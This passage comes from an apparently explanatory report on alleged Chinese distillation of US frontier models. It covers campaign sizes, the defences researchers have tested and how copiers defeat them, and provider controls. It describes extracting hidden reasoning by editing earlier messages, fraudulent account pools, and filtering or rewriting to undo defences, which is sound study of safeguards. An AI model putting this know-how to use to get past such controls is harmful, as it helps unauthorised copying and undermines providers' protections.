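| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 200,000 |
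| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count given | | |

All the counts are minimums. The last column shows each September total divided by the number of days in its period, taking May to July as 92 days. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic gave no period for the February figures, so they can't be turned into daily rates.

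SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, includes 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June. Those exchanges took place between 22 April and 5 June, so adding them to the 151 million would probably count some of them twice. SCSP describes all such numbers as allegations by the provider, with different reporting periods.

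The operators generally reached Claude through resellers and large pools of fraudulent accounts. Some companies also obtained conversations that resellers had recorded, so a count of a company's own requests may miss some of the data it collected. Alibaba's operation, the largest Anthropic has measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. It made Claude write out its reasoning before its answers. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

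### From exchanges to training data

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert estimated how many tokens of training data the February campaigns produced. An exchange is one request and its response, which could be a single sentence or a long programming session. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on, contained 20 billion tokens, and he thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable. By that standard, the two companies had collected enough to improve a model's later training meaningfully.

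Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, hundreds of times the 4 billion that were enough to distil R1. If these figures are even roughly right, the amount of text no longer limits what a copier can learn.

But not all of those exchanges were used to teach a student model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own models' output. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Long programming sessions also include a lot of user-supplied text, which counts towards the total but doesn't come from the teacher.

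Good data can also be hard to use. Lambert points out that training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers can't always predict. He also thinks much of the use of outside models is routine data processing, in which a developer spends many tokens filtering and rewriting to get a few good examples.

A small number of exchanges can still matter, depending on what the student model can already do. Lambert judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would have a negligible effect on its next model. By his conversion, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, close to the amount used to teach R1's reasoning to much smaller models. But those models started with little reasoning skill, while DeepSeek's newest model could already reason well. This part of his argument is also outdated, since by the September figure DeepSeek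 made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

Anthropic has a more direct reason to think the campaigns worked. It says its own research found significant gains in programming, reasoning and using software tools from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But it didn't give scores or describe the student models, so it's hard to tell whether a model already near the frontier would gain as much.

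### The US agencies' stronger claim

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and FBI went further than Anthropic. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

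The agencies base this conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak support, because a company's effort shows that it wanted the data but doesn't measure how much the data improved its models. A company might make millions of requests only because they are cheaper than the alternatives.

The agencies' details about DeepSeek also have inconsistent dates. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, which was built on V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before GPT-5, Grok 4 or any of the listed Claude models came out. The first of those Claude models was released in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out in August and September 2025, after the late 2024 to mid-2025 period in which the agencies say the copying took place.

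The agencies may have meant the updated versions of both models, which DeepSeek released under the same names during 2025. The list would then be plausible for the updates but would leave the original R1 largely unexplained. The models on the list that are clearly older than the original R1 are GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and neither writes long reasoning traces. The list doesn't include o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that preceded R1.

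OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, as Just Security reports. DeepSeek had already denied part of this. In material published with the *Nature* version of the R1 paper in September 2025, it said it hadn't intentionally included text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of its base model's pretraining. But it acknowledged that web pages in its data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. That reply doesn't address the campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026.

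Some Chinese academics object instead to how the debate is framed. According to a memo from Fudan University, the US aims to keep access to AI, and the competitive order around it, in line with US interests. This argument is about motives, so it could be correct even if all of Anthropic's figures were accurate.

The agencies' claim that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is easier to reconcile with the dates. The commentator scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3. Moonshot could have collected data and fine-tuned a model in that time. But Epoch AI uses three months as the rough length of a new training run, so most of K3's training had probably finished before Fable 5 was available. If so, K3 may have gained some skills from Fable 5, but it must have got most of its general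 ability elsewhere.

### What copiers still have to do themselves

Sceptics argue that distillation mainly provides a starting point. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra makes this case in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). Developers first train a model on distilled traces, then use reinforcement learning, which produces the larger gains. In that second stage, the model has to learn from its own attempts which of its habits lead to success. Another model's answers don't show this, so they are of little use.

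The starting point can still save a lot of computation. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a developer lets it try 16 times in each round of training. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

so nearly every round is wasted on that problem. If distilled traces raise the model's success rate to one in ten, the chance becomes

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

and training has something to reinforce in most rounds. R1-Zero shows that a strong base model can manage without this help. The Zyphra researcher accepts that starting from nothing is less efficient, but regards other problems as the usual bottleneck, such as building enough varied tasks and grading the answers reliably.

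Anthropic's reports weaken that last point, because they describe companies using Claude for this work. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement-learning environments, while Xiaomi used it to reconstruct programming environments from recorded sessions and to judge answers. DeepSeek had earlier used Claude to grade responses against a set of criteria. None of these uses requires the student to imitate Claude's answers, so they fall partly outside distillation as defined here. But a company that lost access to Claude would also lose this help.

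Distillation also has substitutes. American developers pay experts in mathematics, medicine and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and the Zyphra researcher sees no reason Chinese companies couldn't do the same at home. They prefer to distil, as Zyphra does, because it costs much less. On this view, blocking distillation would make progress slower and more expensive but wouldn't stop it.

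Talent doesn't explain the gap well, since all sides credit Chinese companies with plenty of it. Even Anthropic calls their talent world-class and says a shortage of computing power holds them back. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts China's strengths in people, energy and data with a large and growing deficit in computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

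Distillation lets a company make up part of that deficit by using the results of someone else's computation, and Epoch AI tried to estimate how much. The R1 students' results suggest savings equivalent to several orders of magnitude of pretraining on MATH-500, but only a factor of several on GPQA. Olmo 3 matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of its methods, so it can account for at most a sixfold saving. From this evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation multiplies a company's effective computing power several times across a broad range of skills, but less than tenfold. If the true factor were three, a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power would perform as though it had about a third.

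Lambert likewise calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, and he thinks Anthropic's concern is fair. But he doesn't consider distillation crucial to what Chinese companies achieve in the later stages of training, partly because they have to do the reinforcement learning themselves.

### How far behind would Chinese models be without it?

The most useful measure would be how many months Chinese models would trail American ones if nobody could distil the American models. Published figures mostly describe the actual gap. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under the combined pressure of export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology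 and a crackdown on distillation. Neither figure isolates the effect of distillation.

The timing suggests that distillation doesn't fully explain why the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed. According to SCSP, the American lead on Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give, and before the large campaigns Anthropic has described. However, earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the figures are approximate readings from a chart. SCSP also cautions that benchmark scores can't distinguish Chinese engineering from distillation.

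Benchmarks may also overstate how closely distilled models match the originals. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can outperform the original if its developer adds good training of its own, so a Chinese model's lead on some task wouldn't rule out distillation as a contributor.

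Epoch AI's estimate of computing savings can be turned into months, but only with an assumption about the speed of progress. Suppose the frontier's effective computing power, meaning its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, grows by a factor of g each year. A saving by a factor of k is then worth

12 × log k / log g months

If k is 3, distillation is worth about nine and a half months when g is 4 and less than six months when g is 10. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and they probably overstate the loss from a successful ban, since companies would turn to paid experts or spend more on reinforcement learning.

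tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose a different way to divide the gap. They separate homegrown capability, which comes from China's own computing power, talent and data, from capability that depends on the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and ordinary help from American models, as well as distillation. They want to know whether China could catch up if American companies deliberately slowed down, and they give distillation particular attention because it is plausibly important and relatively easy to fix.

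Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American advantage lies more in having about nine times as much computing power than in being months ahead. If distillation saves a company several times its computing power, as Epoch AI guesses, it would offset a substantial part of that advantage, but not all.

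## Can answers stay useful to readers but useless for training?

When a provider returns text to its customers, a student model can learn from whatever a reader can learn from. A worked solution that shows a person how to solve an equation also shows a student model the method. Several research groups have still tried to alter answers so that they serve readers but teach student models badly, an approach known as output perturbation. These defences often work well against a copier who trains on the altered text unchanged, but much less well against one who cleans or selects the text first.

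Such a defence could work to some extent because readers and student models use text differently. A reader may skim the reasoning and mostly needs the final answer to be right, whereas a student model is trained to predict every token, including those a reader would skip. A provider could therefore try to put the changes that harm training where readers will mind them least.

### Simple changes to finished answers

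Jiang's *DistillGuard* tested nine ways of changing an answer after the teacher writes it. Three used another model to paraphrase the answers lightly, moderately or heavily, and three replaced some answers with plausible wrong ones. The others removed the reasoning or cut off long answers. The last column shows the average fall in the teacher's own scores on the same three tests, which measures the harm to honest users.

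| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, programming | Student, conversation (out of 10) | Fall in teacher's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
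| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing gave almost no protection, and the student trained on the heaviest paraphrases did slightly better at mathematics than the one trained on the originals. Jiang concludes that if an altered answer is still correct and carries about the same information, a student learns about as much from it. Wrong answers did more harm to users than to copiers. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the teacher's own mathematics score fell by 23.5%, while the student's fell by less than 2%.

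Only removing the reasoning had a large effect, and only on mathematics. It also cut the teacher's own score on MATH-500 from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is surprising, since deleting the steps after the teacher has written them shouldn't make its final answer wrong. The drop may partly reflect how the experiment stripped or graded the answers, so a provider that hides the steps but returns the same conclusion might avoid this drop.

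Jiang's nine defences don't use any information about what would mislead a student. More elaborate methods do.

### Distorting the probabilities

Early work focused on the probabilities a teacher model returns with its answers. In 2021, Haoyu Ma and colleagues proposed a "nasty teacher", an image classifier they trained to stay accurate while corrupting its logits. Given a photo of a BMW, this classifier could still answer "BMW" but rank "carrot" above "garbage truck", so a student model trained to match its probabilities would learn the wrong similarities between classes.

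With this approach, the same input generally produces the same corrupted output. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antidistillation Sampling* that a copier can therefore save pairs of inputs and outputs, learn to reverse the corruption and recover the original logits. A copier can also ignore the probabilities and train on the answers alone.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, apply a related idea to language models. Let X be the text so far, Y the correct next token and Z the teacher's logits. They measure what a student could gain from the logits beyond the correct token by the conditional mutual information

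I(X; Z | Y)

This is how much the logits, Z, reveal about X to someone who already knows Y. The defence multiplies the logits by a matrix M to give Z′ = M · Z. M is trained to keep the correct token likely while making the new logits push a proxy student in a different direction from the old ones. The provider uses this proxy student as a stand-in for the copier's student model, which is unknown.

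Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying by a matrix M never increases this information. An invertible matrix leaves it unchanged, however, so any protection has to come from how they train M. In their experiments on several models, including the Llama 3 series, the trained matrix significantly weakened four methods of distilling from logits while preserving the teacher's accuracy.

Even a perfect version would have a limited effect. Fang and colleagues note that if Z′ contained only the correct token, the copier would be left with ordinary training on text. Most outside copiers already rely on such training.

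### Choosing tokens that mislead a student

Savani and colleagues propose antidistillation sampling, which favours tokens that are plausible under the teacher model but would make a student trained on them worse at the task. The provider estimates this effect using a proxy student with parameters φ.

Before the teacher answers any queries, the provider measures the proxy's loss ℓ(φ) on a set of reasoning traces. A high loss means the proxy predicts good reasoning badly. The provider then calculates the gradient g = ∇ℓ(φ), the direction in which changing the parameters raises this loss fastest.

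For each possible next token x, the provider wants to know how much the loss would rise if the proxy trained on x. Training on x moves the parameters along ∇log p(x; φ), where p(x; φ) is the probability that the proxy gives to x. For a small step, the rise in the loss is proportional to

Δ(x) = g · ∇log p(x; φ)

Calculating this directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. But the same product also gives the rate at which log p(x) changes when the parameters move along g. The provider can therefore estimate it with two slightly altered copies of the proxy, one a little worse at the task (φ + εg) and one a little better (φ − εg):

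Δ(x) ≈ [log p(x; φ + εg) − log p(x; φ − εg)] / 2ε

One forward pass through each copy gives the value for every token at once. Δ is positive when the worse copy finds a token more likely than the better copy does. The teacher then picks its next token with probability proportional to

exp( log p(x) / τ + λΔ(x) )

Here p(x) is the teacher's own probability, τ is the temperature and λ is the strength of the defence. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary sampling.

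Suppose the teacher is partway through a solution and is choosing between three words. In this invented example, ε is 0.01 and τ is 1:

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Worse copy | Better copy | Δ | Sampled at λ = 0.2 | Sampled at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.60 | 0.495 | 0.505 | −1.0 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| then | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| perhaps | 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.195 | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

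With the stronger setting, the teacher writes "perhaps" about three times as often as it otherwise would. A reader could follow the solution with any of the three words. But over hundreds of tokens these choices accumulate, and some cause the teacher itself to make mistakes.

### What the teacher and the student lose

Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a student with 3 billion. The proxy came from a different model family from the student, which makes the test more realistic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the undefended teacher scored 72% and a student trained on its answers scored up to 52%. When the defence lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4%, the student's score fell to as low as 40%. When they instead raised the temperature until the teacher lost the same amount, the student still scored about 52%, so the defence's effect didn't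 come from randomness alone. In a milder setting, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%.

Making the traces worthless to the copier required a much larger drop in the teacher's accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student ended up worse than before distillation only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to about 70%. A teacher that falls from 90% to 70% gives three times as many wrong answers, which few customers would accept.

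Accuracy scores also miss some of the damage. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found defended traces that switched languages or broke into fragments before reaching the correct answer. They also found that antidistillation sampling increased their teacher's processing time per batch from 25.8 to 89.2 seconds, because the proxy has to run alongside the teacher. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, tested antidistillation sampling with another teacher and found that 10% of its responses contained repetition loops and 19% had no final answer.

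### Building the defence into the teacher

A provider can train the defence into the teacher beforehand, so that it doesn't have to run a proxy while answering users. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) retrains only the teacher's last layer, which produces the logits. The training rewards the teacher for being correct and for differing from what a proxy student would predict. The second reward applies only to the reasoning, so it doesn't directly push the teacher towards wrong final answers.

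One defended teacher gained 1.5 percentage points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, but lost 2.4 points on a science test. A small Llama student's scores fell by 9 to 21 points on four benchmarks, and a small Gemma student lost as much as 39 points on one of them. Making the adversarial part of the training about three times stronger reduced both the teacher's and the student's scores to nearly zero. Li and colleagues describe the comparison student once as a student of the undefended teacher and once as a model without any distillation, which makes the size of these losses hard to interpret.

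Later tests of DOGe were less favourable. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that it lowered student performance by only 4.38%. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay applied it to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, the average response grew from 247 tokens to 1,465, largely because the text degenerated. One student still reached 91% on GSM8K because the early part of each response remained intact and contained what the student needed.

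Dao and colleagues instead leave the teacher unchanged and attach a small adapter that adjusts its logits. During training, a proxy student helps identify the tokens where imitation is most fragile. The adapter changes the probabilities there, but mostly among tokens that are already likely, which keeps the text readable. The provider can adjust the defence's strength without retraining. A batch takes 31.5 seconds, about a fifth longer than without a defence.

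On GSM8K, the adapter usually hurt the student somewhat more than antidistillation sampling did for the same loss of teacher accuracy. Dao and colleagues then tested a copier who discards the fifth of the traces that the student's base model finds most surprising:

| Teacher's accuracy with the adapter | Student, all traces | Student, filtered traces | Recovered by filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.7% | 55.5% | 56.4% | 0.9 points |
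| 83.5% | 50.8% | 54.0% | 3.2 points |
| 79.2% | 47.3% | 51.8% | 4.5 points |
| 65.1% | 34.2% | 44.6% | 10.4 points |

Filtering removed more of the effect of stronger defences, perhaps because larger changes are easier to spot. At the mildest setting, most of the protection survived this particular filter. Readers may still lose something the accuracy scores don't measure. In a blind check, 36 of the adapter's 50 traces contained strictly valid reasoning, compared with 31 of 50 for antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be chance.

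### Rewriting the reasoning

The largest reported effect comes from letting the teacher answer normally and having another language model rewrite its reasoning. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, one model proposes rewriting instructions, and the researchers score each by how badly proxy students do after training on the rewritten traces. Students trained on traces from the best instruction scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH. Their accuracy was up to 61% lower than with the original traces.

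The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. But the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the rewriter had about 120 billion. A company protecting its strongest model has no stronger model to correct it, so it shouldn't expect the same gain. Rewriting every answer with a large model would also be expensive.

The same researchers tested two responses by a copier. One passed the traces through a small paraphrasing program before training, and the other gave more weight to the most informative steps. Both made the student worse. These results are encouraging for the defence, although neither copier used a capable language model to repair the reasoning. (The researchers also use rewriting to mark students so that an owner can recognise them later, which is a separate purpose.)

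*Answer-then-Edit* also changes the trace after the teacher has answered. It complicates the presentation to draw the student's attention away from the central line of reasoning.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay alter the teacher's style as it writes by adding fixed vectors to its internal activations. They call their four styles scratchpad, distractor, dead-end and jargon. In the distractor style, the teacher discusses an unrelated problem before turning to the right one. Three of the four students tested lost between 9% and a little over 11% on GSM8K, while the strongest lost 6% to 7%. The distractor style alone cut one student's accuracy by up to 32%.

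This method avoids much of the conflict between serving readers and hindering copiers by giving the altered style only to accounts that a detector has flagged. Honest users get covertly altered answers only if the detector flags them by mistake. The method depends on this detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume rather than build. In a simulation, student models scored clearly worse only when at least 75% of their training examples carried the altered style. When half or fewer did, they scored about as well as without the defence, so a copier who kept half of their requests on undetected accounts would lose little.

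Ngo and Chattopadhyay also show why a test with a weak paraphraser is poor evidence of how a defense will fare against a stronger copier. An older paraphrasing model failed to repair their traces. But when they told a general language model with 14 billion parameters only to remove irrelevant material and write plainly, it made the traces easy to learn from again. For three of the styles, students seemed to learn more readily from the repaired traces, apparently because the long digressions gave the rewriter more detail to keep.

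### How the copier's resources change the result

Most of these defences have been tested against a copier who asks each question once and trains on every answer. Libon and colleagues, a group at ETH Zurich, want every claim of resistance to specify a query budget (how many requests), a data budget (how many different prompts) and an interface profile (what the service accepts, how it processes its answers and what it returns). They don't count local work on the collected answers, such as filtering and training, against either budget because the provider can't control it.

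Libon and colleagues applied this framework to antidistillation sampling, using the same teacher, proxy and student as Savani and colleagues. They fixed the data budget at 5,231 GSM8K questions and considered only settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy.

They began with one request per question, as in the original test, but deleted repetitive passages before training. This step needs no extra queries and no knowledge of how the defence works. With this change alone, distillation raised the student's accuracy at every setting they considered, including those where it had appeared to lower accuracy in the original evaluation.

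In a further test, the copier could ask again when an answer was wrong. At the defence's three mildest settings, a query budget of twice the data budget restored the student's accuracy almost to its level without the defence. Depending on the query budget, the same defence could reduce the student's accuracy by about 40% or by only a few percent.

The stronger settings are vulnerable for a related reason. They make the teacher wrong more often, so honest users also have to repeat their questions. If the teacher answers correctly half the time, a user needs two attempts on average. Libon and colleagues gave the copier as many attempts as an honest user would need, and the student recovered almost completely at these settings. A provider can't easily prevent this by limiting repeated questions, because its own defence makes honest users repeat them.

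They also let the copier supply the first word of each response, using a feature called prefill. This raised the student's accuracy by about five more percentage points. With larger query budgets, prefill nearly removed the defence's effect at every setting. DeepSeek's API offers prefill, while Anthropic dropped it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Asking again after a wrong answer is easiest when the copier can tell that the answer is wrong. GSM8K comes with correct answers, and programs can check much mathematics and code. Errors in legal advice or essays are harder to detect, so the near-complete recovery may not extend to those subjects. The copier can delete repetition without knowing whether an answer is correct, so that method doesn't have the same limitation.

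### A copier who chooses what to learn from

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, model the problem as a game between a teacher and a copier. The teacher can change its answers only within a limit, so that they stay useful. The copier can give some of the released answers more weight in training, also within a limit. Each answer y to a prompt x has a value v(x, y), which measures how much training on it would help the copier. The teacher tries to minimise the average value of the answers the copier trains on, and the copier tries to maximise it.

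When the other side's behaviour is fixed, each side's best response has a simple form:

Teacher: released probability ∝ original probability × exp(−λv)

Copier: training weight ∝ released probability × exp(ηv)

The teacher makes valuable answers rarer, and the copier gives the remaining ones more weight. Antidistillation sampling is an approximate version of the teacher's rule, with −Δ as the value. Substituting the teacher's rule into the copier's gives

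training weight ∝ original probability × exp((η − λ)v)

If η equals λ, the two changes cancel. For example, if half of the original traces are useful (v = 1) and half are useless (v = 0), then at λ = 1.1 only a quarter of the traces the teacher releases are useful. A copier who gives each useful trace three times the weight of a useless one brings the useful traces back to half of the training.

Even with this cancellation, the copier has half as many different useful traces, and it must be able to tell which ones are useful. Allouah and colleagues' copier does this by checking whether training on a trace would reduce the student's errors on a separate set of examples. The differences can be obvious. One defended trace broke off after a sentence and repeated the word "raiding".

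On GSM8K and MATH, students that weighted their traces this way scored roughly 50% higher in relative terms than students that treated all traces equally, so a student that seemed to reach only 30% would reach about 45%. Allouah and colleagues call this a lower bound on what leaks because their copier sends no new queries and doesn't repair any text.

The same game also yields a faster defence, called Product-of-Experts. It uses the ratio between the teacher's and a proxy student's probabilities as a rough measure of an answer's training value, because a student should learn most where the teacher is much more confident than it is. On GSM8K, generating text with this defence took about 1.6 times as long as with none, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. The slower defences looked clearly stronger against ordinary students, but they lost much of their advantage once the students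 could weight their traces.

### Which claims survive

The claim that altered answers become useless for training has not held up for antidistillation sampling, the method researchers have tested most, or for stylistic corruption when the copier uses a capable rewriter. Trace rewriting has the strongest reported result, but that result comes from tests against only a weak paraphraser and a reweighting method. A capable rewriter might defeat it too, unless trace rewriting destroys information that the rewriter can't reconstruct.

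The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that output perturbation can make copying more expensive because the copier needs extra queries, a rewriting model or a trusted set of examples. Mild perturbation can also lower a student's score with little loss in the teacher's performance, and most of the logit adapter's effect survived one simple filter. Perturbation may discourage a small operator, but a company that can make more than a million requests a day could probably afford to make twice as many.

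The remaining protection may also matter less once the student goes on to reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that traces only need to give a student its first successes on harder problems, which reinforcement learning can then build on. It also found that antidistillation sampling strong enough to hurt the student usually degraded the teacher significantly too. Jiang suggests that a copier could even discard the altered reasoning and use the correct final answers to train the student to produce its own reasoning. A defence that preserves correct answers for readers can't prevent this.

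Nearly all of this evidence comes from teacher models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics. Larger teachers might be able to produce reasoning that misleads more subtly, but copiers would also have better models to repair it with.

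## Do account controls and hidden reasoning stop copying?

A company can limit who receives its model's answers and leave out the reasoning, rather than making the answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic and OpenAI now combine several such controls, and by their own measurements these have greatly reduced the hidden reasoning that copiers obtain. The effect on what a student model learns is less clear, because copiers can still train on answers and summaries or switch to another provider.

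### Checking who is asking

A provider can start by refusing some customers. In February 2026, Anthropic said it didn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It had also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

A single account may still look harmless, so providers also try to work out which accounts belong to the same organisation. A request for careful data analysis, for example, is unremarkable on its own but suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. Anthropic found groups of accounts that shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and were active at coordinated times. It then used network addresses and request metadata to attribute each group to a company.

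Unauthorised distillation is hard to detect because honest customers do many of the same things. The Frontier Model Forum lists common methods, such as asking a model to explain how it grades another model's answers, and warns that people also use every one of them for benign reasons. Detection therefore relies heavily on the scale and repetition of requests, so a small operation may not stand out.

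Detecting and stopping a campaign can also take time. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. OpenAI announced on 30 September 2026 that it had recently identified and disrupted a campaign whose earliest known activity was in the first week of July. Some responses are now much faster. According to Xu Chao (许超), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began.

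### Keeping the reasoning hidden

Companies typically hide reasoning traces from users because the traces are such good training material for other models. Anthropic's *확장된 사고를 통한 구축*, a developer guide to extended thinking, explains that Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning, with more detail in the first few lines. Customers still pay for all the original reasoning tokens.

The API returns Claude's full reasoning trace as an encrypted "thinking block" that the customer can't read. The customer's program sends the block back with the next message so Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

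Copiers found that changing the earlier part of a conversation could expose the hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the check the company added in response. When a developer sends back a block of this reasoning, the API compares the developer's instructions, the list of available tools and all the earlier messages with those that produced the block. If anything differs, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, removes the block so that Claude answers without its old reasoning.

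Suppose a customer asks Claude to fix a program, gets an answer with a thinking block, and then rewrites the original question before continuing. Claude will never receive the old reasoning together with the new question.

Anthropic also ties some blocks to the account that produced them. Accounts in the same parent organisation can read one another's blocks, but the API drops a block from any other account. This protects private information if someone leaks a conversation, and it makes old material less useful to a copier who opens new accounts after a ban.

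| Claude models | Accounts that can't edit earlier conversation | Reasoning tied to an account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. Its technical documentation also describes a restriction on moving reasoning between models, so that Opus 5.5, for example, can't read reasoning blocks from the more capable Fable 5.1. Without this restriction, a copier could take a strong model's reasoning to a model with weaker safeguards and try to extract it there.

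OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. O'Shei reports that if someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API drops the reasoning that followed it. OpenAI's classifiers also look for hidden reasoning in what a model sends to outside tools.

Unlike detection, the editing rule doesn't require the provider to guess whether a customer is a copier. But it also applies to ordinary developers. Many programs rewrite old messages to shorten a long conversation, and their owners may have to change that code. Removing the blocks instead can significantly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap.

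### Blocking attempts and charging for them

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to detect attempts to extract reasoning. According to Xu, the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, close to the rate for the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to develop biological weapons.

Even a low rate of false positives can affect many honest customers. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 10,000 are extraction attempts, and its classifier catches 90% of the attempts. It blocks 9,000 attempts, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it also blocks 9,990 honest requests, which is more than half of all the requests it blocks. If the errors were independent, an honest program that makes 100 requests in one session would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

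The false-positive rate also doesn't measure how many attempts get through. OpenAI has published more direct evidence. In its internal tests, O'Shei reports, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI combines model training with safeguards, detection and enforcement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one measure. The company also chose the attacks, and an adaptive attacker might find better ones.

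A 0.2% success rate could still be worthwhile for someone with unlimited free attempts. Anthropic therefore gives stricter usage limits to accounts that keep trying. On 24 September 2026, it also resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the charge matters. If every attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is

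c / p

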